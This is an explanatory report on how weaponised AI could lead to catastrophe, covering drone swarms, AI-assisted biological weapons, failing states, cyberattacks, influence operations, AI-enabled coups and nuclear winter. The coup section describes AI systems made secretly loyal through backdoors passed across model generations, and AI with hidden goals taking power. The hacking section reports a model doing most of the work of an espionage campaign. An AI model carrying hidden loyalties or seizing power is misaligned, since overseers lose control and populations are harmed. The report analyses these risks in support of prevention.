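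The war in Ukraine has made the military forecast obsolete. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted attack drones that year. A month later, Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of various types in 2024. Both figures are claims by governments at war. They also don't match the categories in the Janes estimate exactly, since it probably covered larger and more expensive aircraft, but different definitions alone cannot explain so large a gap. China, whose factories make most of the world's small civilian drones, could probably outproduce both countries. Aguirre's scenario for a million deaths uses two million drones, less than half the number Ukraine planned to buy in 2025.

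The same figures cast doubt on the assumption that half of the drones would succeed. If half of 4.5 million drones had each killed someone, more than two million Russian soldiers would have died in about a year, and no serious estimate of Russian losses comes close to that. Many drones miss or lose their signal, and many others attack vehicles and buildings. Small attack drones typically cost several hundred dollars, so the $1,000 figure implies only two or three drones per death. That may be true of skilled units on good days, but it cannot be true of the whole fleet.

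Suppose instead that each death takes 20 drones at $500 each. Killing a million people would require 20 million drones and $10 billion, excluding delivery costs. Ukraine would need more than four years to buy that many drones at its planned rate, but the United States spends more than $10 billion on its armed forces every week. Under these assumptions, the objection about production doesn't rule out a million deaths, although it is still a reason to doubt that drones could kill tens or hundreds of millions.

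### Delivery and defence

Small drones cannot fly far. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* reports that a cheap drone in 2018 had a battery life of about ten minutes and a range of one or two kilometres. Drones with a two-kilometre range can cover less than 13 square kilometres from one launch point, so an attacker would need at least 48 launch points to cover a city of 600 square kilometres. To kill a million people across several regions of the world, the attacker would have to set up launch points in dozens of cities without anyone noticing, or send large carrier aircraft through the cities' air defences.

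Getting two million drones into position would be much harder than carrying their weight. At 100 grams each, they would weigh 200 tonnes, or about ten lorryloads. Ukraine has shown that positioning drones covertly is possible on a small scale. In June 2025 it used trucks to smuggle 117 drones deep into Russia and attacked air bases with them, an operation that took more than 18 months to prepare, according to Volodymyr Zelensky. An attack with two million drones would be about 17,000 times as large. Maas and colleagues also think it would be hard for terrorists to prepare anything of this size undetected, which leaves states as the main concern.

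People disagree about how well defences would work. After the film appeared, sceptics pointed out that simple nets can stop a drone that has to touch its victim. Turchin replies that a drone could carry a tiny single-use gun, and that a swarm could attack a net repeatedly until it broke. He also considers lasers, gun turrets, jamming and defensive drones, and finds that each is expensive, has a short range or needs a clear line of sight. A state can therefore use them to protect a headquarters but not every home.

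But Turchin compares the best possible attack with today's defences. Ordinary walls already delay a small drone, and defenders can save many lives without stopping every drone. If they cut the drones' success rate from 50% to 5%, Aguirre's cost per death rises from $400 to $4,000, and killing a million people would take 20 million drones instead of two million.

The software may also fail even if nobody defends against it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how AI can misidentify targets in unfamiliar terrain. This weakness would matter even more in a global attack, because the drones would encounter many unfamiliar climates, buildings and kinds of clothing at once. Since every drone would run similar software, a single flaw or clever countermeasure could disable most of the swarm. An average success rate of 50% might therefore mean an even chance of near-total success or near-total failure.

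### Who would want such a weapon?

States that want to kill on this scale already have other means. A US B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million, according to estimates collected by Maas and colleagues. If one killed 100,000 people, it would cost $49 per death, or $70 including a share of the bomber's price. Swarms cost several times more per death, even on Aguirre's assumptions. Their main advantage is that they are easier to obtain, because building a drone doesn't require enriched uranium or plutonium. A government without nuclear weapons might see a swarm as the best available substitute.

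Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons analyst whom Maas and colleagues quote, thinks a swarm could match the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not modern thermonuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues infer that armed forces would probably use swarms to supplement their nuclear deterrents rather than replace them. This makes it less likely that a nuclear power would build a swarm specifically to kill civilians.

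However, swarms might be more tempting to use. They would leave buildings and farmland intact, cause no fallout, and could in principle select victims by uniform, face or apparent ethnicity. A government could tell itself that it was killing only its enemies. It could also use that selectivity to repress its own people, but deaths within one country would not amount to a global catastrophe.

A state could also build an enormous swarm for ordinary military reasons. Maas and colleagues point out that in 2020 the US Navy was already discussing how to fight "super swarms" of up to a million drones. Turchin compares this with the nuclear arms race, in which the Soviet Union built around 100 times as many weapons as it needed to do unacceptable damage to the United States. It did so because it expected to lose most of them to a first strike or to missile defences. Two rivals who expected to lose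 most of their drones could both end up with many more than they needed. A deliberate order, a mistaken command or a cyberattack could then turn this stockpile against civilians. This seems a more plausible route to mass killing than a programme designed for that purpose, because every step except the last has an ordinary military justification.

Fewer drones might be enough if they attacked something many people depend on. Maas and colleagues consider strikes on nuclear power stations, shipping canals and crop-growing regions, as well as swarms that spread chemical or biological agents. They also mention attacks on any future system for artificially cooling the climate, since temperatures could rebound disastrously if it stopped. They doubt that most of these attacks would kill a million people, and saboteurs could carry them out without autonomous weapons.

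### Turchin's conditions

Turchin asks what it would take for drone swarms to kill nearly everyone, which would be much harder than killing a million people. He rounds the world's population up to ten billion, so one $30 drone per person would cost $300 billion, even if every drone worked and reached its victim. He thinks a superpower might spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, so the price per drone would have to fall to $10 or less. He expects $1 drones to become possible, because making a thousand times as many of something tends to cut its unit cost to about a seventh.

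He sets other conditions besides cheap drones. The drones would need a range of more than a thousand kilometres, perhaps with the help of larger carrier drones, and would have to overcome defences. States would have to be in an intense arms race or a world war, and willing to use swarms as strategic weapons against civilians. Finally, cheap robots would have to arrive before highly capable general AI.

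Events since 2018 have not favoured this combination. Turchin relied on a projection that consumers would buy 67 million drones in 2021, but they bought only about five million in 2020. Ukraine and Russia now build millions of drones, yet a useful one still costs hundreds of dollars. At $1,000 per death, killing everyone in the world would cost about $8 trillion, or roughly three years of global military spending. General AI has also advanced much faster than drone prices have fallen. On the other hand, great-power rivalry has grown, and drones can now recognise a person without the heavy, power-hungry computers that Turchin described.

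Turchin puts the chance of extinction through drone swarms at about 1%, but gives no calculation to support it. He thinks swarms are much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war that also involves nuclear and biological weapons. Bunkers protect people from drones but are obvious targets for nuclear weapons, and a disease could reach remote places that drones and nuclear weapons would not.

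Maas and colleagues' conclusion that swarms are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves in the near future still holds under the new production figures. But it now depends on delivery, defences and motive, and motive can change much faster than an industry can. Founders Pledge reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus give a 75% chance that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. A global catastrophe would require one million deaths, 20,000 times that threshold.

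### Weapons that spread by themselves

To kill twice as many people with drones, an attacker needs at least twice as many drones. A contagious disease works differently, because every victim can produce more of the weapon. If each infected person infects *R* others, the number of new cases after *g* rounds of infection is:

new cases = initial cases × *R*^*g*

Suppose an attacker infects ten people and each case leads to two more. The 17th round of transmission would produce about 1.3 million new cases. After another six rounds, total infections would exceed 160 million, and if 1% of those people died, the disease would have killed more than 1.6 million. The attacker would have had to pay only to infect the first ten people. Travellers would carry the disease between regions, so the attacker would not need to transport it.

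This growth slows as people become immune, avoid each other or receive vaccines, and it never starts if *R* is below one. But a disease can reach the required scale. Covid-19 killed many millions of people across every inhabited continent, whereas no drone attack has killed anywhere near a million. If a biological weapon does not pass from person to person, an attacker has to produce and spread enough of it to reach every victim.

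Contagion removes the scaling limit, but it also makes weapons unattractive to most armies. Nobody can aim an epidemic or call it back, and it may spread to the country that released it. Turchin therefore expects superpowers to rely less on biological weapons than on other kinds, even though biological weapons may be much cheaper. The greater concern is a small group or a reckless government that does not care who dies.

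### What AI adds to biological weapons

AI could help such a group by explaining published science, planning work and solving problems that would otherwise require an expert. Giving novices this help increases the number of people who could make a known weapon. A separate danger is that more specialised systems could help experts design something new, which could make the worst possible weapon more destructive.

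An invented example shows why the number of capable people matters. Suppose one person in ten million would release a pandemic disease if they could. If 30,000 people have the necessary skills, the expected number of attackers among them is 0.003. If AI raised the number of capable people to 30 million, the expected number of attackers would rise to three, even though the share of people who want to cause a catastrophe had not changed.

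The best direct evidence on novices suggests that AI had not done anything like this by 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little relevant experience to attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory with or without help from language models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. A laboratory trial is more informative than a written test because a model may answer questions well without being able to teach someone delicate manual work.

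A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect, though. If the groups were equal in size and a fifth of the unaided novices completed a task, AI would have had to raise that share to about a third for the difference to be statistically significant. The participants were also novices, so the result is weak evidence of how AI would affect a trained biologist's performance. The models dated from mid-2025 and are now several generations old.

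Developers' judgements about newer models are less reassuring. Anthropic's policy sets one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed but doubted that tests for these thresholds would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

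These judgements are consistent with the trial by Hong and colleagues, which measured what novices achieved with older models. A company deciding on safeguards has to consider what a newer model might enable, and may reasonably act before anyone has proved that the model helps attackers. However, the company is also judging its own product. There is still no public evidence that AI has helped anyone to make a weapon capable of causing a pandemic, and an attacker would need materials, equipment and secrecy as well as advice. AI-assisted disease nevertheless looks more likely than a drone swarm to cause a global catastrophe, since a single successful attack could be enough, though such a catastrophe would not necessarily end humanity.

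### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States renounced biological weapons by treaty in the 1970s, but no treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons. The main talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of that year, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that states at least begin negotiations.

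*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. After overnight talks, the conference agreed early on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. A group of government experts will develop a text and recommend its legal status. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that a binding agreement is "still open; it's not closed".

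Most states support a treaty. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries backed binding rules at the conference, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate. But the opponents include some of the countries most likely to build large swarms.

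The other military powers were divided. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian, lists China, Iran and Ukraine among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. It reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. Diplomats told the Guardian that American delegates had looked for a compromise while Russia obstructed the talks in bad faith.

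States could leave this forum and write a treaty elsewhere, as they did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. Russia could not then block the text, but it would not have to sign it. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the cluster munitions ban. A similar treaty might still make autonomous weapons less respectable and harder to buy, which would restrain smaller states more than great powers.

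An agreement's content would matter as much as its legal status. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It wants to prohibit weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would cover slaughterbots but allow the guns that defend ships against missiles.

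Inspectors would find it difficult to verify such a ban. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that some attack drones can already switch between asking a person for approval and acting alone. A drone looks the same in either mode, and an army could change the mode with a software update. Defining autonomous weapons is also a problem. One influential proposal would count a weapon as autonomous only if it expanded its own abilities beyond human expectations without any human involvement, which would exclude almost every weapon that armies use. Limits on numbers and range might be easier to verify than limits on software, and they would address mass killing more directly, but the countries fighting in Ukraine would be very unlikely to accept them during the war.

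### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can refuse to supply the technology, as Anthropic did in the dispute that led the Trump administration to ban its products. According to Founders Pledge, that dispute centred on Anthropic's policy against letting AI kill without a human in the loop.

The dispute shows that a developer can set a limit and accept a serious commercial penalty for it. It also shows that one company can achieve little alone, because a government can turn to a competitor with fewer restrictions. The Pentagon did not give up on autonomy. In April the US military established an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Founders Pledge.

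Anthropic's refusal also has little bearing on swarms. A large language model might help to plan an attack or coordinate thousands of drones, but a slaughterbot needs only enough software to fly, recognise a person and steer towards them. Engineers can build that from widely available image-recognition tools, which no single company can withhold. AI developers have more influence over biological weapons, because attackers would get help from the most capable general models. Safeguards on those models can deny that help to many people at once, unless equally capable models are freely available elsewhere.

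## How could weaponised AI make states fail or entrench dictatorship?

Weapons that need few operators can shift power even if they never kill on a global scale. A militia might use them to fight an army it could not have faced before. This can lead to state failure, in which the government loses control of force and can no longer keep order or provide basic services. A president might also use them to replace soldiers who could refuse an order. This can entrench a dictatorship, in which a few people control force so completely that nobody can remove them.

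A failed state could contribute to existential catastrophe only by setting off further disasters elsewhere, but a permanent worldwide dictatorship could itself be the catastrophe.

### Armed groups with drones

An armed group could bring down a government by buying cheap drones, using them to kill troops and destroy vehicles, and taking territory until the government controls too little of the country to run it. AI would help most with the fighting, because autonomous drones need neither trained pilots nor a radio link.

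Drones have become easy to buy. The conflict monitor ACLED counted 469 armed groups that had deployed them, including militias, gangs and cartels, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) trace rapid progress in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and around Lake Chad since 2023, when groups dropped improvised bombs from commercial quadcopters. Some groups now fly drones that can pierce armour, or that trail a fibre-optic cable and so cannot be stopped by radio jamming, and one attack used a swarm of 25 drones.

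JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, is the most active of these groups in Mali. Its recorded drone strikes rose from fewer than 10 in 2024 to about 80 in 2025, an ACLED analyst said in The Guardian's *Côte d’Ivoire wary of jihadist threat in north* (2026). In September 2026, JNIM ambushed a target near the town of Niono, first with drones and then with fighters on the ground, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026).

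Mali is far along this path. On 25 April JNIM and a separatist movement, the Azawad Liberation Front, struck the capital and three other towns, killed the defence minister and captured the northern town of Kidal. In September JNIM killed at least 50 soldiers at one camp. Drones explain only part of these losses. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) reports that a suicide bomber killed the minister, and that JNIM usually arrives on motorcycles, loots a camp and leaves before aircraft can respond. The army also lost its aerial intelligence when French and UN forces left the country.

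Mali's government has not fallen. In October, after months of air strikes, its army and Russian partners retook Kidal, which the rebels had left without a fight. allAfrica reported that a month later the town was almost empty and the governor had not returned. It also reported that JNIM began to blockade Tonka, a town near Timbuktu, at the end of November.

There is much less evidence that AI made a difference. Lyammouri told reporters that fighters use AI to produce training material and press releases, and that offline AI tools help the groups' drones avoid detection and jamming. But drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable avoid jamming without AI, and the only tool named is Mistral, a language model that could explain how to modify a drone but would not normally fly one.

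Drones have done more damage in Sudan, where the army has fought the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since April 2023. Strikes have hit 15 electricity substations since early October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sudan’s power grid nears collapse* (2026), and a Sudanese rights group blames the RSF for them. The strikes also shut down the country's largest thermal power station, and one dam now supplies more than 70% of the electricity. The power cuts threaten hospitals and the irrigation of winter crops, and allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that they have disrupted clean water supplies.

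A government that cannot provide power or water over much of its territory meets an important part of the definition of state failure. But drones did not start Sudan's collapse. The war began over a plan to merge the RSF into the army, and electricity production had already fallen from 4,400 to 1,100 megawatts before the latest attacks. The RSF is also better equipped than a small militia with hobby drones. One of its drones carried four missiles, and Sudan says the United Arab Emirates supplies the drones, which the Emirates deny. Reporting on the strikes gives no sign that AI guided them.

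The strikes may even reflect the RSF's weakness. Al-Monitor's *RSF turns to drones, new fronts as Sudan battlefield pressure grows* (2026) links an earlier wave of attacks to the group's limited supply lines and its difficulty mounting ground offensives. The army retook Khartoum in May 2025 and said this summer that it had captured several towns in the Kordofan region. Drones cannot occupy a city, but they can destroy a transformer it depends on hundreds of kilometres behind the front, so an armed group can use them to make a country ungovernable even if it could not govern the country itself.

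### Hacking power, payments and water

AI could give hackers a similar power to disrupt, without aircraft. To bring down a state this way, they would have to break into the computers that run essential services, stop those services, and keep them off long enough for the government to lose control. AI can help find weaknesses and write malicious code, which lets a smaller or less skilled team attack more targets.

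Hackers attacked Poland's energy system on 29 December 2025, in freezing weather. They struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. The attack damaged equipment and cut operators' remote contact with the farms, but no one lost power or heat. The farms kept generating, and security software at the heating plant blocked a program designed to destroy its data. Polish investigators suspected that a language model had helped to write another data-destroying program, which the hackers used against a manufacturing company. Poor security, including default passwords, seems to have helped the hackers more than AI did.

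AI played a much larger part in an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The company judged that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers broke into only a few of their targets, where they stole information but did not disable anything. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work. No public case yet combines this degree of automation with a long failure of power, payments or water.

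How long an outage lasts matters because states survive short ones. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, but engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. In Sudan, drones destroyed transformers, and an official expects the damage to last for months. Hackers can sometimes destroy machinery too, but otherwise they can prolong an outage only by repeatedly breaking back in while defenders try to lock them out.

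An attack on many systems at once would be harder to contain. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin imagines hackers aiming a virus at one country's banks. It spreads around the world because businesses and public services everywhere rely on AI models with the same flaws, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money. The scenario is fictional, but a hacker who would need twenty successful attacks to breach twenty banks running different software might need only one if the banks all depended on the same vulnerable model.

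### Influence operations

False material could weaken a state if it led enough people to stop believing officials, courts and election results, and then to stop obeying officials and courts. AI makes such material cheaper to produce and more fluent, but it can have this effect only if people notice it, believe it and act differently because of it.

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough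 to draw official denials.

The operators of one hoax posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into organising events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. After a Polish outlet covered one event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation five on a six-level scale of impact. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that this was the highest rating OpenAI had given.

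The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles four and the comments two, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. In June OpenAI had described a Chinese operation against American data centres that showed no meaningful reach beyond its own activity. All these operators produced text easily, but the Iranians reached a larger audience when real editors published it.

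AI's contribution to the Russian operation was modest. OpenAI said that AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work, and that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. They also asked it to find events they could falsely take credit for. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught. He thinks AI mattered more to the Iranians, because it helped them write articles that seemed authentic to editors.

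The operations circulated false stories and provoked politicians, but there is no evidence that they left any institution unable to act. However, OpenAI can detect only people who use its products, and a more careful group could run a freely available model on its own computers.

Romania came closer to a political breakdown. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the little-known candidate who had won it. Nobody has shown that AI decided the result. Some voters trusted the court less because it had cancelled their votes. But the institutions kept working. Romania held a new election in May 2025, and the court rejected a challenge to the result.

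### How one failure could lead to others

Even the complete collapse of Sudan or Mali would be a local disaster unless it spread. It can spread through refugees, who can strain neighbouring states. Sudan's war has driven some 13 million people from their homes, many of them into other countries that were already poor.

Neighbouring states may also join the fighting. According to allAfrica, Sudan's army-aligned government says attackers launched 187 one-way drones from Ethiopian territory between February and October 2026. Ethiopia has denied that the RSF operates from its territory. Drones make such disputes harder to settle because a government can let others launch them from its soil and then deny involvement. If Sudan retaliated against a base in Ethiopia, its civil war could become a war between the two countries.

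A collapse would threaten the whole world more directly if the government lost control of nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. In April 2023 fighters seized Sudan's national public health laboratory, which held samples of polio, measles and cholera, and the World Health Organization warned of a high biological risk. No outbreak is known to have followed. A laboratory that held an engineered pathogen would be far more dangerous than one that held these familiar diseases.

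The closest nuclear precedent is the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991, which left nuclear weapons in four new states. By the end of 1996 all the weapons were in Russia, partly thanks to American money. Thieves stole small amounts of weapons-grade material from poorly guarded sites, but nobody is known to have built a bomb with it. The armed forces that guarded the warheads kept working, which might not happen in a civil war. Pakistan has roughly 170 warheads and fights several insurgencies, so its weapons would be harder to secure if the state collapsed.

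State failure also makes it harder for countries to act together. A government that controls only its capital can't report a new disease in the provinces or inspect a suspicious laboratory there, and its neighbours have less attention for treaties. This gradual loss of resilience is central to Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk.

How far failure spreads depends on how many further states each failed state brings down. If the average is *c*, and *c* is below one, a single failure eventually leads to this many failures in total, including itself:

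total failures = 1 ÷ (1 − *c*)

At *c* = 0.2 the total is 1.25 states, and at *c* = 0.8 it is five. If *c* reached one, the formula would set no limit on the total, and collapse could spread until no vulnerable states remained.

History suggests a low figure, despite some terrible exceptions. After Libya's government fell in 2011, fighters and weapons moved south and helped start the rebellion in Mali. The violence later reached Burkina Faso and Niger, and it is now growing further south. Deaths in the borderlands of Benin, Niger and Nigeria more than tripled to over 1,000 between 2024 and 2025, according to Newswav's *Islamic militants increase attacks in Benin, Niger and Nigeria borderlands, group says*. Still, none of these states has disappeared in the fifteen years since Libya's government fell.

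The worst modern case followed the genocide in Rwanda. More than a million refugees, including many of the killers, fled into what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and two wars there drew in armies from across the region. One disputed estimate puts deaths at 5.4 million by 2007, most of them from disease and hunger. Even this disaster was not a global catastrophe, because the deaths occurred in one part of the world.

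Many failed states have recovered, at least in part. Liberia and Sierra Leone ended their civil wars in the early 2000s, and power has since passed peacefully between elected governments in both. But Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and the present one still does not control the whole country. Martin sees no obvious path from state failure to existential catastrophe, except through the spread of dangerous weapons technology.

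Most of these recoveries depended on outsiders, such as the peacekeepers and donors who helped Liberia and Sierra Leone. AI could make recovery harder if the same drones or hacking tools damaged many states at once, because fewer functioning governments would be left to help. This has not happened, and whether humanity could recover without outside help is a question about global collapse rather than failed states.

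### Soldiers who might refuse

Weaponised AI could also entrench dictatorship. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight, police to make arrests and officials to carry out policy. If enough of them refuse, the dictator's orders have no effect. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing these people with systems loyal to one person.

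Soldiers' refusal to follow orders can matter a great deal. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Officers later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag lawmakers out. They held back, and the lawmakers voted to end martial law within about three hours of the declaration. But one officer's refusal may not be enough. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian would not lead troops against protesters in Beijing, so the government used other commanders, whose soldiers killed at least several hundred people.

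Suppose a coup needs ten units, and each commander has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is about 35% (0.9^10). If one AI system controls all ten units, the plotters need one system to obey instead of ten commanders.

Commanders influence one another's decisions. Davidson and colleagues note that soldiers in established democracies stay loyal to democratic institutions partly because they expect other soldiers to do the same. Soldiers are more likely to refuse to join a coup when they expect others to refuse, but a coup can succeed quickly once officers begin to think that others will go along. An army of machines would not be influenced by such expectations unless its designers had built in some equivalent.

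An AI system that reliably refused illegal orders would be a stronger safeguard than a human officer, because a president could not frighten it or promise it a promotion. But it is hard to decide what counts as illegal. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may give contradictory orders, and a machine that sides with the president by default could decide the outcome. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about who sets limits on how the military uses AI.

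Repression today still needs many people, but automation can greatly extend surveillance long before it replaces those who carry out arrests. In 2019 Human Rights Watch analysed an app that police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang used to decide whom to investigate. The app flagged residents for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. It made it easier to pick suspects from among millions of people, but police officers still questioned and detained them.

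### Routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* is about AI systems more capable than the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It identifies three conditions that would help plotters: AI systems that openly obey one leader, AI systems that are secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access by a few people to the most powerful models. With military AI, these conditions could lead to a coup in four ways.

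| Route | How the plotters gain control | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military systems follow one leader even when the orders are illegal | Let no single person direct enough systems to stage a coup |
| Secret loyalty | Developers build hidden obedience into systems that later pass military tests | Independent audits of models, training data and code |
| Hacking | Plotters with far better AI seize or disable many systems at once | Buy systems from several independent suppliers |
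| Secret build-up | AI designs and builds a new force without human staff who might report it | Government oversight of AI developers |

The plotters would not need to control the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, as long as other units did not intervene.

Secret loyalty sounds the most far-fetched. In the report's example, the head of an AI company replaces its engineers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until the armed forces buy weapons that contain it. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until a signal triggers it. But Davidson and colleagues accept that such deception was basic in 2025, and that it would have been hard to add to a prominent model without colleagues noticing. This could change if AI does most of the work of building AI, because fewer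 people would be around to notice.

The other routes depend on exclusive access to the best AI or on armies giving machines control of weapons. If many companies and governments have equally good AI, they can check one another, so a small group will find it hard to seize power. Rapid progress could concentrate access by giving the leading developer a large advantage over its rivals. War or a severe crisis could also lead a government to deploy autonomous forces before anyone has agreed whom they should obey.

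No one has staged a coup of this kind. AI has advanced a great deal since the report appeared in April 2025, but no army has robots that could occupy a capital and run it without human help. Before such robots exist, AI could make an ordinary seizure of power easier. An elected leader could use it to find legal loopholes, produce propaganda and track opponents, while human officials still carried out the orders.

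Critics can also object that a dictator who dismisses the army becomes dependent on AI. If the systems have hidden goals of their own, the coup might put them in power instead. Davidson and colleagues accept that such a coup might succeed only until the AI systems took over. This risk gives a cautious plotter a reason to hold back, but an AI takeover would be no safer for everyone else, and it would make AI a direct existential risk rather than an indirect one.

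### One country or the whole world

A brutal dictatorship that ruled only one country would not be an existential catastrophe, even if it lasted for generations. People elsewhere could still build a good future, and outsiders might eventually overthrow the regime. Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979, and the Allies defeated Nazi Germany. A global dictatorship would have no foreign enemies, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee.

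A world tyranny that eventually fell would not be an existential catastrophe either. A coup would therefore become one only if the new rulers extended their power to every country and kept it indefinitely.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that if AI gave one country overwhelming military and economic superiority, whoever seized power there could go on to dominate the rest of the world. The rulers could then replace even their closest allies with AI and use it to preserve their goals far into the future. Unlike human dictators, AI systems might not grow old or leave quarrelling heirs, but nobody knows whether a regime based on them would last.

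Extending rule beyond one country is the more immediate obstacle. Several states have nuclear weapons and would resist conquest, so the rulers would need a way to disarm, deter or persuade them all. Martin rates worldwide totalitarianism as potentially severe but not very plausible, and considers a modest increase in authoritarianism much more likely, but does not expect that increase to be existential or especially stable. These ratings rest on intuition, as Martin acknowledges, but they are consistent with the fact that no empire has ever ruled the whole world.

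### Defenders, investigators and governments

AI also helps people trying to prevent both outcomes. Software can detect incoming drones, find flaws in a power company's computers before hackers do, and search millions of messages for signs of a coordinated campaign. OpenAI's investigators learned a great deal about the Russian operation because its members had described their work to ChatGPT.

Governments can usually buy more technology than rebels can. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have acquired armed Turkish drones and announced a joint force of 5,000 soldiers. In August 2026, Sudan's army shot down drones that the RSF had launched at several cities (Demir, 2026, *RSF drone attacks target 5 Sudanese cities, military intercepts drones*). Haiti's government uses explosive drones against gangs that control most of the capital.

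Defences still do not stop every attack, as Sudan's burned-out substations show. An attacker can choose any substation, so an army has to protect them all. Backup generators and spare transformers may therefore protect a country better than trying to intercept every drone.

A stronger government may also be illegitimate. Mali's military rulers took power in coups in 2020 and 2021 and dissolved all political parties in May 2025. Drones that help them resist JNIM could also help them stay in office. Martin identifies the same conflict on a larger scale, where surveillance that stops terrorists from obtaining catastrophic weapons can gradually expand into a means of political control.

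Some protections involve much less of this conflict. Spare transformers and secure payment systems help a country survive an attack without giving its president power over citizens. Autonomous police and a database of everyone's movements do give that power, so they need limits that still hold when a government cites an emergency.

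## Would the catastrophe be permanent?

The damage from a nuclear war, a pandemic or the collapse of many states would be permanent only if everyone died or the survivors could never rebuild. To be permanent, a worldwide dictatorship would have to survive everything that has ended other dictatorships.

### Nuclear winter

Hunger could kill more people in a large nuclear war than the explosions. The heat and blast of a detonation start fires across a city. Where there is enough fuel, they can merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air carries soot upwards. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, can stay there for years and spread around the world. It blocks sunlight, so the land cools, less rain falls and crops fail, even in countries that took no part in the war. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental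 Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, adds that the oceans might stay cold for decades after the smoke had cleared.

In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in *Nature Food*. They ran a climate model with six different amounts of soot, simulated harvests and fisheries in the altered climate, and calculated how many people each country could still feed two years after the war. Three of the six cases show the range of results.

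| Soot in the stratosphere | War | Deaths in the attacks | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The Nation's *How Worldwide Famine Would Follow Even a “Limited” Nuclear War* reports, based on this research, that more than 200 million Americans could starve after a regional war 7,000 miles away.

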